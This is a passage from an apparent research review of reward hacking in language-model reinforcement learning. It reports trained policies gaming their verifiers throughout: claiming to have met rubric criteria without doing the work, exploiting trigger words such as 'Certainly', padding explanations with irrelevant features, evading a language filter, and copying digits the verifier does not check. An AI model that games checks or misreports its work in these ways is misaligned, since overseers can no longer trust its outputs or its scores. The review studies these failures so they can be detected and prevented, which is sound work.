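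Their remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion, such as being well organized, gets no reward for that criterion on steps where it is removed.

Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The score still declined, but more slowly. On science, it fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The limited benefit is unsurprising because, on average, the method leaves the comparison between responses unchanged and only adds noise, most of all for responses that stand out on a single criterion. It also can't correct a judge that gives too much credit on nearly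 every criterion.

### What the rubric leaves out

A policy can also get worse when the verifier applies the rubric well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong verifier. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

| | Original model | Trained policy |
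| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only the completeness of responses, which is mainly what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria after training, up from 27.6%, but its score on the error and unwanted-content criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which are easy to append to any answer. The average response nearly tripled in length.

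The result partly reflects how the researchers instructed the judges. Even in the prompt without a rubric, they told the judges to rate conciseness and relevance, to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors, and to rate factual correctness by the number of errors. A longer answer can therefore get a lower rating without being less accurate per claim. As responses to the same prompt met more of the presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Readers still got more false statements and had to read more text to find what they needed.

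The reversal was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where responses grew by about two thirds. The judges without a rubric preferred the original model in about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, and the original model's overall rating was only 0.24 higher.

These errors reached the judge, but often no criterion covered them. The rubric therefore limits coverage much as a claim extractor does, even though nothing is removed from the judge's prompt. A policy gains nothing by disguising a false statement that no criterion penalizes, so this is closer to unpenalized drift than to rewarded omission. Extra content raises the reward, and some of that content is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults or changing the weights, but tested neither.

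### Claims to have met the rubric

Some policies earn credit by describing a good answer instead of writing one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and verbosity among the known exploits of rubric judges. Wang and colleagues measured how far policies can take self-praise.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions in two stages. In one version, the model first imitated answers from a larger model that had been given the rubric and told to maximize its score. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics, under a particular constraint. After 600 steps, the policy's response contained statements that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the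 rubric criteria, but it contained no derivation. The judge still gave it 1.000, although a 7,000-word answer would probably not have fit in the judge's context. A policy trained another way wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

The judge received this response in full and credited work that wasn't in it. A search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses as claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the second policy's.

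Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with stricter instructions. The judge was not to give credit for such claims alone and had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A script removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely called for an answer.

| | Average score of all 4,096 responses |
| --- | --- |
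| Original grading | 0.830 |
| After regrading with stricter instructions | 0.422 |
| After the script checked the quotations | 0.404 |

The flagged responses scored about 0.57 lower on average. Around 96% of the drop came from the new instructions and 4% from the script, so the judge could recognize most of the empty claims once the prompt warned about them. The experiment doesn't show whether the warning or the need to find a quotation helped more, because the same prompt introduced both. The second policy's average barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but only its few flagged responses were graded again, so this is a limited test of whether the stricter judge also rejects good answers.

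False credit also interfered with learning. In 41.2% of groups, all eight responses received full marks, so GRPO could not use the rubric score to distinguish them.

The claims probably began in the imitation stage. The larger model's answers may have mixed statements about meeting the criteria with real content, and reinforcement learning then favored the statements because they were enough to earn the reward. This resembles Countdown-Code, where a small number of cheating examples led to much more cheating later. Removing the instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In a separate run without it, the policy began writing outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it listed what an answer should explain, noted that the answer should provide a quantitative example, and got 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered that policy's average score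 from 0.677 to 0.362.

Requiring a judge to quote the response suits criteria about what a response should contain, because a judge can't quote a missing derivation, for example. Such criteria carry most of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. The requirement helps less with half-met criteria, because the judge can quote the half that is there, and a quotation can't show that a response has no errors. Wang and colleagues also applied the requirement only after training. A policy rewarded by the stricter judge might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote but wrong.

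*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed programs to check criteria where possible and, for each remaining criterion, gives the judge only the context that the criterion requires. A confident closing statement then can't influence the verdict on a derivation elsewhere in the response. However, the judge also never sees a false statement outside the selected context, which brings back the risk that judges with the full response mostly avoid.

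## Experiments that break one stage at a time, and how errors combine

A reward pipeline penalizes a false claim only if every stage handles it correctly. Suppose preprocessing keeps 90% of the false claims in a response, the extractor picks up 90% of those it receives, and the verifier rejects 90% of those it judges. Together they catch

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73,$$

or 73% of the false claims. If training then moves the policy toward wording from which the extractor picks up only half the false claims, the total drops to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 41%. An audit on text from before training would still report 90% for every stage.

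No published study appears to have measured such a drop in a trained policy. The closest evidence comes from pipelines that nobody trains against and from experiments in which researchers break part of a reward on purpose.

### Errors that spread and errors that overlap

Finkel, Manning and Ng described the general problem in *Solving the problem of cascading errors* (2006). Systems for tasks such as question answering ran several language-processing programs in sequence, and each passed on only its best guess, so an early mistake could cause errors in later stages. The paper proposed sampling from each stage's possible outputs instead.

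Newer systems have the same weakness. *VākQA* (2026) tests question answering in spoken Telugu. Translating the correct text of the questions lowered the answer score from 3.63 to 2.74, and systems that also recognized the speech scored between 2.44 and 2.80. In one case, speech recognition got the word for ringworm wrong, and the answer changed from "fungus" to "heat". Errors can also cancel out, and speech recognition improved the answers to 4.8% of the questions, though it made 11.9% worse.

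Multiplying the stages' rates gives the right total if auditors measure each rate on what the previous stage passes on. If they test each stage separately on clean input, the product is right only when the stages' misses are unrelated. If each of three stages misses 10% of false claims in such tests, together they catch 90% when they all miss the same claims and 70% when they miss entirely different ones.

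Stages often fail on the same inputs. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (1994) tested this by correcting earlier errors by hand before running the translation stage. Translation succeeded on 82.5% of the 653 utterances that had caused no earlier error, but on only 63.3% of the 188 that had. From these counts, translation succeeded on 78.2% of all utterances when earlier errors were corrected, and 77.6% of utterances reached it without an error. If the stages failed independently, multiplying these rates would give a success rate of 60.7% for the real pipeline. The actual rate was 64.1%, because the failures overlapped more than they would by chance.

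This also makes it hard to say how much damage one stage does to the next. In one part of *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, the final judging step had an error rate of 31.4% after clean earlier steps and 47.5% after imperfect ones. But some papers may have been harder at every step. Most of the judging errors came from the judging itself, and only 15.7% followed an imperfect step.

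In *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a language model extracts a structured list of claims, citations and calculations from each response, and programs check the list against written requirements. Ball, who works at Superficial Labs, reports that extraction error fell from 11.4% to 3.2% as extractors improved, and that each one-point drop in error was associated with a drop of about 0.8 points in the trained model's violation rate. The main method fine-tunes the model on corrected responses, so these figures don't show how a policy would respond if an extractor's mistakes affected its reward.

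Combining several extractors lowered the error further, to 1.4%. If three extractors each erred independently 3.2% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time, so real extractors probably share many mistakes.

Judges certainly do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language-model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

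$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. This overlap makes a panel less useful, because an added judge catches few extra false claims if it misses the same ones as the others. In a chain, overlap helps, because any stage can lose a false claim, and fewer are lost in total when the stages lose the same ones.

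Checker errors cluster within GRPO groups too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reported the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier, and 0.66 for a larger model on partial data. Groups in which all responses received the same reward were more than six times as common as they would be if every response had the same independent chance of passing. Differences in difficulty between problems probably account for part of this.

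### A task with an exact true reward

Most of the training experiments described earlier estimate the true reward with a stronger judge or a larger set of tests. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward.

An access-control program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The policy model receives the situation, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out which features determined each decision by trying every alternative.

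The central idea is a *minimal sufficient reason*. This is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take, and that no longer does so if any member is missing. A deterministic extractor lists the features that the explanation cites. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall, $R$, is the share of a single reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The exact reward is

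$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R} - \text{penalties},$$

with penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, which gives a reward of 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of faulty verifier by changing one part of this calculation in each. They trained Qwen3-4B against each for 150 steps, using GRPO's group-relative advantages. The exact verifier also scored every response, but its scores did not affect training.

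Before training, they tested each verifier on prepared explanations whose cited features they controlled. *Selection error* is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. The average gap is the mean of the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is *optimistic* if this gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative.

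| Verifier | What it changes | Selection error | Average gap | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards citing enough features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Drops precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
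| Extraction noise, 5% | Randomly adds or removes cited features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | Same | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | Same | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats some related features as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Omits one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses Claude Haiku to list the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

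Where two values are given, they come from two random seeds. The true reward before this training was 0.731, and each final value has a standard error of about 0.02.

### Four outcomes

With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations with extra cited features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. In the first run, the verifier's score on new situations was 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations used fewer words, so a length check would have missed the change. The recall-only verifier had the same effect.

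Both are verifier errors. The extractor listed every irrelevant feature, and the scoring formula had no penalty for them.

The outcome-only verifier soon stopped providing a training signal. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so the rewards within most groups were equal and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The true reward ended at 0.714, close to its starting point.

Random extraction errors weakened learning. If each of ten features has a 15% chance of being changed, the extracted list is altered for about 80% of responses. The true reward ended at 0.821 with 5% noise, 0.678 with 15% and 0.641 with 30%. The last two are below the starting value, so the policy got worse during those runs.

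The other verifiers did little or no harm. The one with outdated rules gave much lower scores than the exact verifier but usually ranked responses in the same order, and GRPO depends more on the ranking than on the level of the scores.

The noise experiment provides little evidence about whether a policy can learn to hide content from an extractor, because the faults it introduces are random. A feature is equally likely to disappear however the policy words it, so the policy can't learn a wording that the extractor misses. With real extractors, wording can affect what gets missed. Some claim extractors, for example, skip hedged or ambiguous sentences.

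The run with the language-model judge is a better test, because Claude Haiku's mistakes could depend on wording. The true reward ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. It would have fallen behind if the policy had learned to mention irrelevant features in ways that Haiku missed but the deterministic extractor found. This was a single run of 150 steps, so a longer one might have turned out differently.

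The exact reward is similarly limited because it's exact only for the features that the deterministic extractor finds. A policy trained on it could score well by wording irrelevant reasons so that the extractor misses them. Arunkumar and colleagues checked the extractor with a language model but not with people. The Haiku run is somewhat reassuring because its policy never trained against the deterministic extractor and still improved by that measure.

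### From selection error to damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the gap between a policy's final true reward and 0.871, the average final true reward when training uses the exact reward. This counts missed improvement as well as decline. For the sufficiency verifier, average damage was 0.218, of which about 0.078 was a fall below the starting point and 0.140 was missed improvement.

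Let $s$ be the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps with unequal rewards in the group. The fitted rule is

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta s u,$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. The close match is less impressive than it looks, since the researchers fitted the rule after the runs. For the outcome-only verifier, the rule predicts less than half of the damage.

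A plausible explanation for the difference is that an optimistic verifier rewards bad behavior, such as citing everything, which the policy can learn to do more often, while a pessimistic one withholds reward from good responses, which wastes training but gives the policy less to exploit.

However, the same verifier can be optimistic on one set of texts and pessimistic on another. The Haiku judge was pessimistic on the prepared explanations but scored the policy's own starting responses at 0.884, when their true reward was 0.731. The optimistic $\beta$ would have predicted damage of about 0.13, but the measured damage was 0.006.

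Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program for different hardware and repeated the experiments with Qwen3-4B and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, well below the original 0.218. Noise also did less damage than before. In the main repeat, 5%, 15% and 30% noise lowered the final true reward by 0.024, 0.018 and 0.071.

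Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error, by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.3. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is fairly well supported but its size is uncertain. In tests, neither the number of trained parameters, nor the compression of the model, nor the numerical precision explained the smaller damage.

They also suggest that padding hurts a policy only once the policy is competent enough. More fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the damage to Phi from 0.017 to 0.087, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

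The padding carried over to real access-control policies that the model hadn't trained on. The model cited nearly everything relevant (recall 0.965) but also cited irrelevant material (precision 0.702). Its combined score of 0.779 was still the highest of the six models tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. The combined score alone would not have revealed the padding.

### Faults with a trigger

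Egashira and colleagues deliberately gave verifiers faults that a policy could learn to exploit. Each faulty verifier gave the wrong verdict when a response had a particular feature. They trained two models for 500 steps on decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four responses per question.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
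| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

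With "Certainly" as the trigger, Qwen's accuracy on new questions improved but stalled at 64.3%. With "python", it ended at 0.6%, compared with the 85.6% it would have reached with the correct verifier.

Both policies changed more than the one word in their answers. With "Certainly", the responses began with that word and continued with mostly sound arithmetic. Once nearly all of them contained it, they earned the same reward and learning stopped. With "python", the policy wrote what looked like Python code and then invented its output. Training reinforced this way of answering, which happened to produce bad arithmetic.

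To predict which of these would happen, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a correct verifier. A positive value means that these responses tend to be better than the others in their group. The team tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run each. Four examples cover the main cases.

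| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" did about as badly before training but was less common. The policy learned to get the right answer without that phrase, so the fault had no effect.

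Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that accuracy loss follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the trigger's initial frequency. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify", so it separates the disastrous trigger from the harmless one. But it can't rank all four triggers, because the two with positive products reduced accuracy while "let me verify", with its small negative product, didn't. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them, which fits the results better. Frequency mostly determines whether a bad trigger takes hold, and conditional advantage determines whether a trigger that takes hold causes a stall or a collapse.

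A trigger has no effect if the policy never produces it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in this task, so it learned as if the verifier were correct.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" worked only 50% of the time, the policies didn't exploit it. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. But the original definition of that advantage uses the correct verifier, so its value doesn't depend on how often the fault works and can't explain the result. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, and honest answers soon earned more.

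A verifier with fewer errors at the start could do more harm. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers so that it accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies did worse, apparently because training now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Occasionally using a correct verifier helped with some of these faults. Using one at every tenth step mostly prevented the stalls, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

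### Answering in Chinese

In another experiment, the verifier rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, even if the answer was correct. At first, almost no correct answers earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that kept the detector from recognizing the response as English.

These policies changed the form of their text to get past a filter, and hiding content from an extractor would require something similar. OLMo's solution is especially relevant because it worked only by confusing the software. But the verifier still required a correct answer, so neither policy used the new form to conceal a mistake. The filter also affected almost every response, so it created a much stronger incentive than an extractor that misses an occasional claim would.

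The language filter also produced the most direct evidence of how two faults combine. Egashira and colleagues added it to the verifier that accepted "Certainly". The combined verifier rejected any response that met both conditions. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and eventually learned the arithmetic, so the filter had protected it from the other fault. OLMo, trained with the same two faults, collapsed completely. Multiplying error rates could not have predicted either result, because each policy's response to one fault changed how often it triggered the other.

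### Why random errors mostly slow learning

The random errors in the arithmetic experiment did much less harm than the triggers. Right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones as long as $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ is positive, and the policy can't make a random error in its favor more likely.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversed rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, which gives a $J$ of zero, the model learned nothing.

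Plesner and colleagues, who argue that an imperfect verifier is good enough, found that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains the difference. If all eight responses in a group are correct and the verifier reverses all eight rewards, the rewards remain equal and the reversal has no effect. If it reverses only one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is correct.

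Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although its $J$ was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors in training with a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Errors that only slow learning can still lower the final score if training ends too soon, which may be why OLMo reached only 80.0% when the arithmetic verifier rejected half of the right answers. In an early version of the access-control experiment, with a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of updates, 15% noise drove the true reward down to 0.083. One run with the exact reward also collapsed, so that version was unstable even without noise.

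Real verifiers don't make purely random errors either. Plesner and colleagues also trained against a language-model verifier with four billion parameters, and the best reward was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a verifier with 30 billion.

$J$ also weights false positives and false negatives equally, but studies disagree about which does more harm. In Rad and colleagues' code-generation experiments, the score was 20.8 without errors. At a $J$ of 0.3, it fell to 14.6 when most errors were false positives and to 16.0 when most were false negatives. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Mitsuhashi and others in which false negatives did more harm on GSM8K's grade-school problems.

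Dividing by the standard deviation could explain both results. If the verifier accepts a share $a$ of all responses, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers in a large group is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}.$$

Suppose $J$ is 0.7, with either 30% false positives or 30% false negatives. When the policy is right 10% of the time, false positives reduce this difference to 44% of its error-free value, and false negatives reduce it to 82%. When the policy is right 90% of the time, the two figures swap. False positives should therefore do more harm on hard tasks, and false negatives on easy ones. Both results are consistent with this, since the code task was hard and GSM8K is fairly easy for many models, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

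### When reward rises and correctness falls

$J$ can't describe a policy that moves toward the particular responses a verifier misjudges. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes that case mathematically for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), assuming that the verifier never rejects a right answer and that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps.

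Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of right answers is then $p(1-q)$. Correctness falls while the reward rises when

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because more accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up, but right answers have fallen from 40% to 36% of all responses.

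A second condition describes when $q$ grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make right, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. Then $q$ grows if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor wrongly accepted answers over right ones. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$. Wrongly accepted answers can therefore contribute to the growth of their own share, even though they receive no more reward than right ones.

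In a small simulated task, the result depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also ran an experiment close to rewarded omission, using a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones contained errors. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

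The verifier in effect had an extraction stage that kept only the last two digits, so a response earned full reward whenever those digits were right, whatever errors it had elsewhere, and otherwise earned nothing. The policy shifted to responses with errors only in the unchecked part, although correct responses would have earned just as much, presumably because copying the hint was easier than applying the rules. The researchers had also made the exploit easy to find by putting it in every prompt. Before that training, they had fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were wrong answers that the verifier would accept, which also made the exploit easier to find.

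The training records could not have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier's verdicts are the only information about correctness, a run in which every accepted answer is right can produce the same records as one in which many are wrong. When they added correct labels for a quarter of the accepted responses and used them to adjust the updates, the model reached 95.2% correctness.

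## What the cases share and which checks would have caught them

The main cases follow in roughly the order of the pipeline.

| Case | Stage | What the stage dropped or misread | Did this raise the reward? | What exposed it | What fixed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok's query rewriter | Preprocessing | Whether the cap had cut a rewrite off | Probably not | Rising length and cut-off rate | A small penalty |
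| Geometry3K | Extraction | The degree mark, so right answers failed | Leaving out the mark did | A review of the checker | A corrected checker, after training |
| Last two digits | Extraction | Errors in the earlier digits | Yes, though right answers earned as much | Exact answers | Correct labels for a quarter of accepted responses |
| Medical citations | Verification | References without a DOI skipped the stricter check | Probably | A count of DOIs | Nothing yet |
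| Google's shortcut penalty | Verification | Shortcuts the model didn't admit | Yes | Separate counts of hacks and admissions | Keeping the reasoning from the grader |
| LeetCode puzzles | Verification | The real tests never ran | Yes | Running them separately | Closing the loophole |
| Openers such as "Solution" | Verification | The judge accepted empty answers | Yes | Responses under 30 tokens | A retrained judge, tested offline |
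| Self-praise in rubric training | Verification | The judge credited claims of merit as content | Yes | A phrase search and stricter grading | Required quotations, after training |
| Invented biographies | Aggregation | The formula overpaid for each extra claim | Yes | A separate correctness score | Equal weights |
| Access-control explanations | Aggregation | Irrelevant reasons cost nothing | Yes | An exact reward | A precision term |

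In most of these cases, either the verifier received the bad content and overrated it, or the formula gave that content too little weight. The last-two-digits task is the clearest example of a stage discarding the errors, which its designers intended.

Unlike in the other cases, hitting the TikTok cap probably earned no reward, which affects the choice of check. When a fault raises the reward, someone can notice it by comparing the reward with an independent score, because the two will diverge. Drift leaves the reward flat, so someone has to measure the drifting behavior itself to detect it.

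The cases also differ in how common the behavior was before training. In Google's run, 11.2% of hacks were already silent at the start, and nearly half of the medical references had no DOI. Checking a few hundred ordinary responses would have revealed either pattern. But the untrained LeetCode policy replaced its tests, or tried to, in only 0.09% of responses. An audit of 500 responses would have had a 36% chance of including at least one such attempt, and an audit of 5,000 would have had a 99% chance.

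Some exploits also take a long time to appear. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, five of ten runs on the same mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A short pilot with one seed could easily miss either kind of fault.

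### Before training: fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing tests software by giving it many unusual inputs and looking for ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies it to reward verifiers. A generator alters answers in set ways, such as mentioning the reference number before giving a different final answer. The verifier meant for training and a stricter one then score each altered answer. If the training verifier accepts an answer that the stricter one rejects, the acceptance may be a false positive.

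The study planted bugs in several verifiers and then fixed them one at a time. A mathematics checker that took the first number in a response accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marker before the final answer reduced this to 28, adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance then reduced it to zero. For tool calls, in which a model names a program and supplies its inputs, a checker that looked only for the required fields accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the values in those fields was the most useful fix.

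In 94 of 100 trials, a search found an exploit in the loose mathematics checker within two attempts. A simple learning program that chose among ready-made answers ended with an average reward of 0.97, although only 17% of its answers were right. Both results come from fixed pools of answers that contained many exploits, and the study trained no language model, so the results don't predict how quickly a language model in training would find the same bugs.

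A fuzzer could have exposed several of the faults in the table if someone had thought to include the right inputs. A blank answer would have tested the judge that accepted "Solution", and a program that redefines `run_tests()` would have tested the LeetCode environment. For the degree mark, the right input would have been a correct answer in an unusual form. For the citation reward, it would have been a real paper with a wrong DOI, scored with and without the DOI.

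Such inputs are hard to think of in advance. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for text that it would wrongly accept. The search pushed the false positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They then fine-tuned a judge to reject what they had found. Over ten training runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search still found text that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Fuzzing is worth doing because it removes the exploits a policy is most likely to find, but a clean result doesn't prove that none remain.

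Fuzzing wouldn't have found the drift at TikTok. The relevance model gave the shortened text a reasonable score, so there was no wrong verdict to find.

### Before training: coverage at each stage

A checker can also have a low false positive rate because it read very little. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* ran 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, a widely used program for checking structured data. jsonschema could not parse any of them, so it accepted none and its false positive rate was zero. The test doesn't show whether jsonschema would catch a wrong call that it could parse.

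For this reason the study reports coverage, the share of answers that a checker can parse. On 100 mathematics answers, 40 of them right, the Math-Verify library parsed 90 and accepted 10 wrong answers. A stricter checker based on computer algebra parsed only 76 and accepted no wrong answers. Both accepted all 40 right answers, so the lower coverage did no harm here. It could do harm with a real policy, which may write right answers in forms that the test set didn't include.

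In factuality training, the important number is how much false content survives each stage. An auditor can measure this by writing texts with known errors and recording which errors remain at each hand-over. Arunkumar and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they measured selection error using prepared explanations for 60 situations. Some explanations were accurate, while others were incomplete, had irrelevant reasons added, stated the wrong decision or cited only irrelevant features.

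The same test on 14 real access policies gave similar results, with a selection error of 0.488 for the verifier that checked only the decision. Training on these policies wasn't informative, however, because they were so easy to explain that 85 of 150 steps produced no update even with the exact reward, and no verifier did measurable damage.

Each falsehood planted to test a claim extractor should appear plainly in one text and in a harder form in another, such as hedged, next to an ambiguous pronoun, or past the length limit. Suppose the extractor picks up 90% of the plain falsehoods and 20% of the hedged ones. If the policy hedges 5% of its false claims, overall coverage is 86.5%, which sounds acceptable. If training raises the hedged share to 60%, coverage falls to 48% even though the extractor hasn't changed. The gap between the two detection rates is therefore a better warning than the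 average.

Planted errors can also reveal a missing claim, unlike the human audits described earlier. No published factuality study appears to have tested every stage with planted errors in different wordings.

### In the reward: treating unreadable text as failure

Designers can remove much of the incentive to hide content by scoring unreadable text lower than any readable response can score. The factuality reward of Chen and colleagues does this. All three of its terms are zero or positive, so the −1 for a malformed response is always the lowest possible score.

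The citation reward doesn't meet this condition, because an answer with no detected references gets −1 and an answer with only fabricated ones gets about −2. Goyal added the −1 to stop the policy from avoiding penalties by citing nothing. If it were lowered to −2.1, the bottom of the scale, an honest answer without references would score no better than one full of fabricated ones. A better rule would give the lowest score only to answers that have citation markers but no readable reference list. Goyal's program already looks for numbered markers in the text, so it could distinguish these answers from ones that cite nothing.

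This strictness causes false negatives, because some unreadable answers are right. A designer can recover some of them by sending rejected answers to a second reader. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the rejected answers, which raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The similar arrangement by Huang and colleagues raised the average by 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. A second reader also adds false positives, which the study of the smaller model didn't report.

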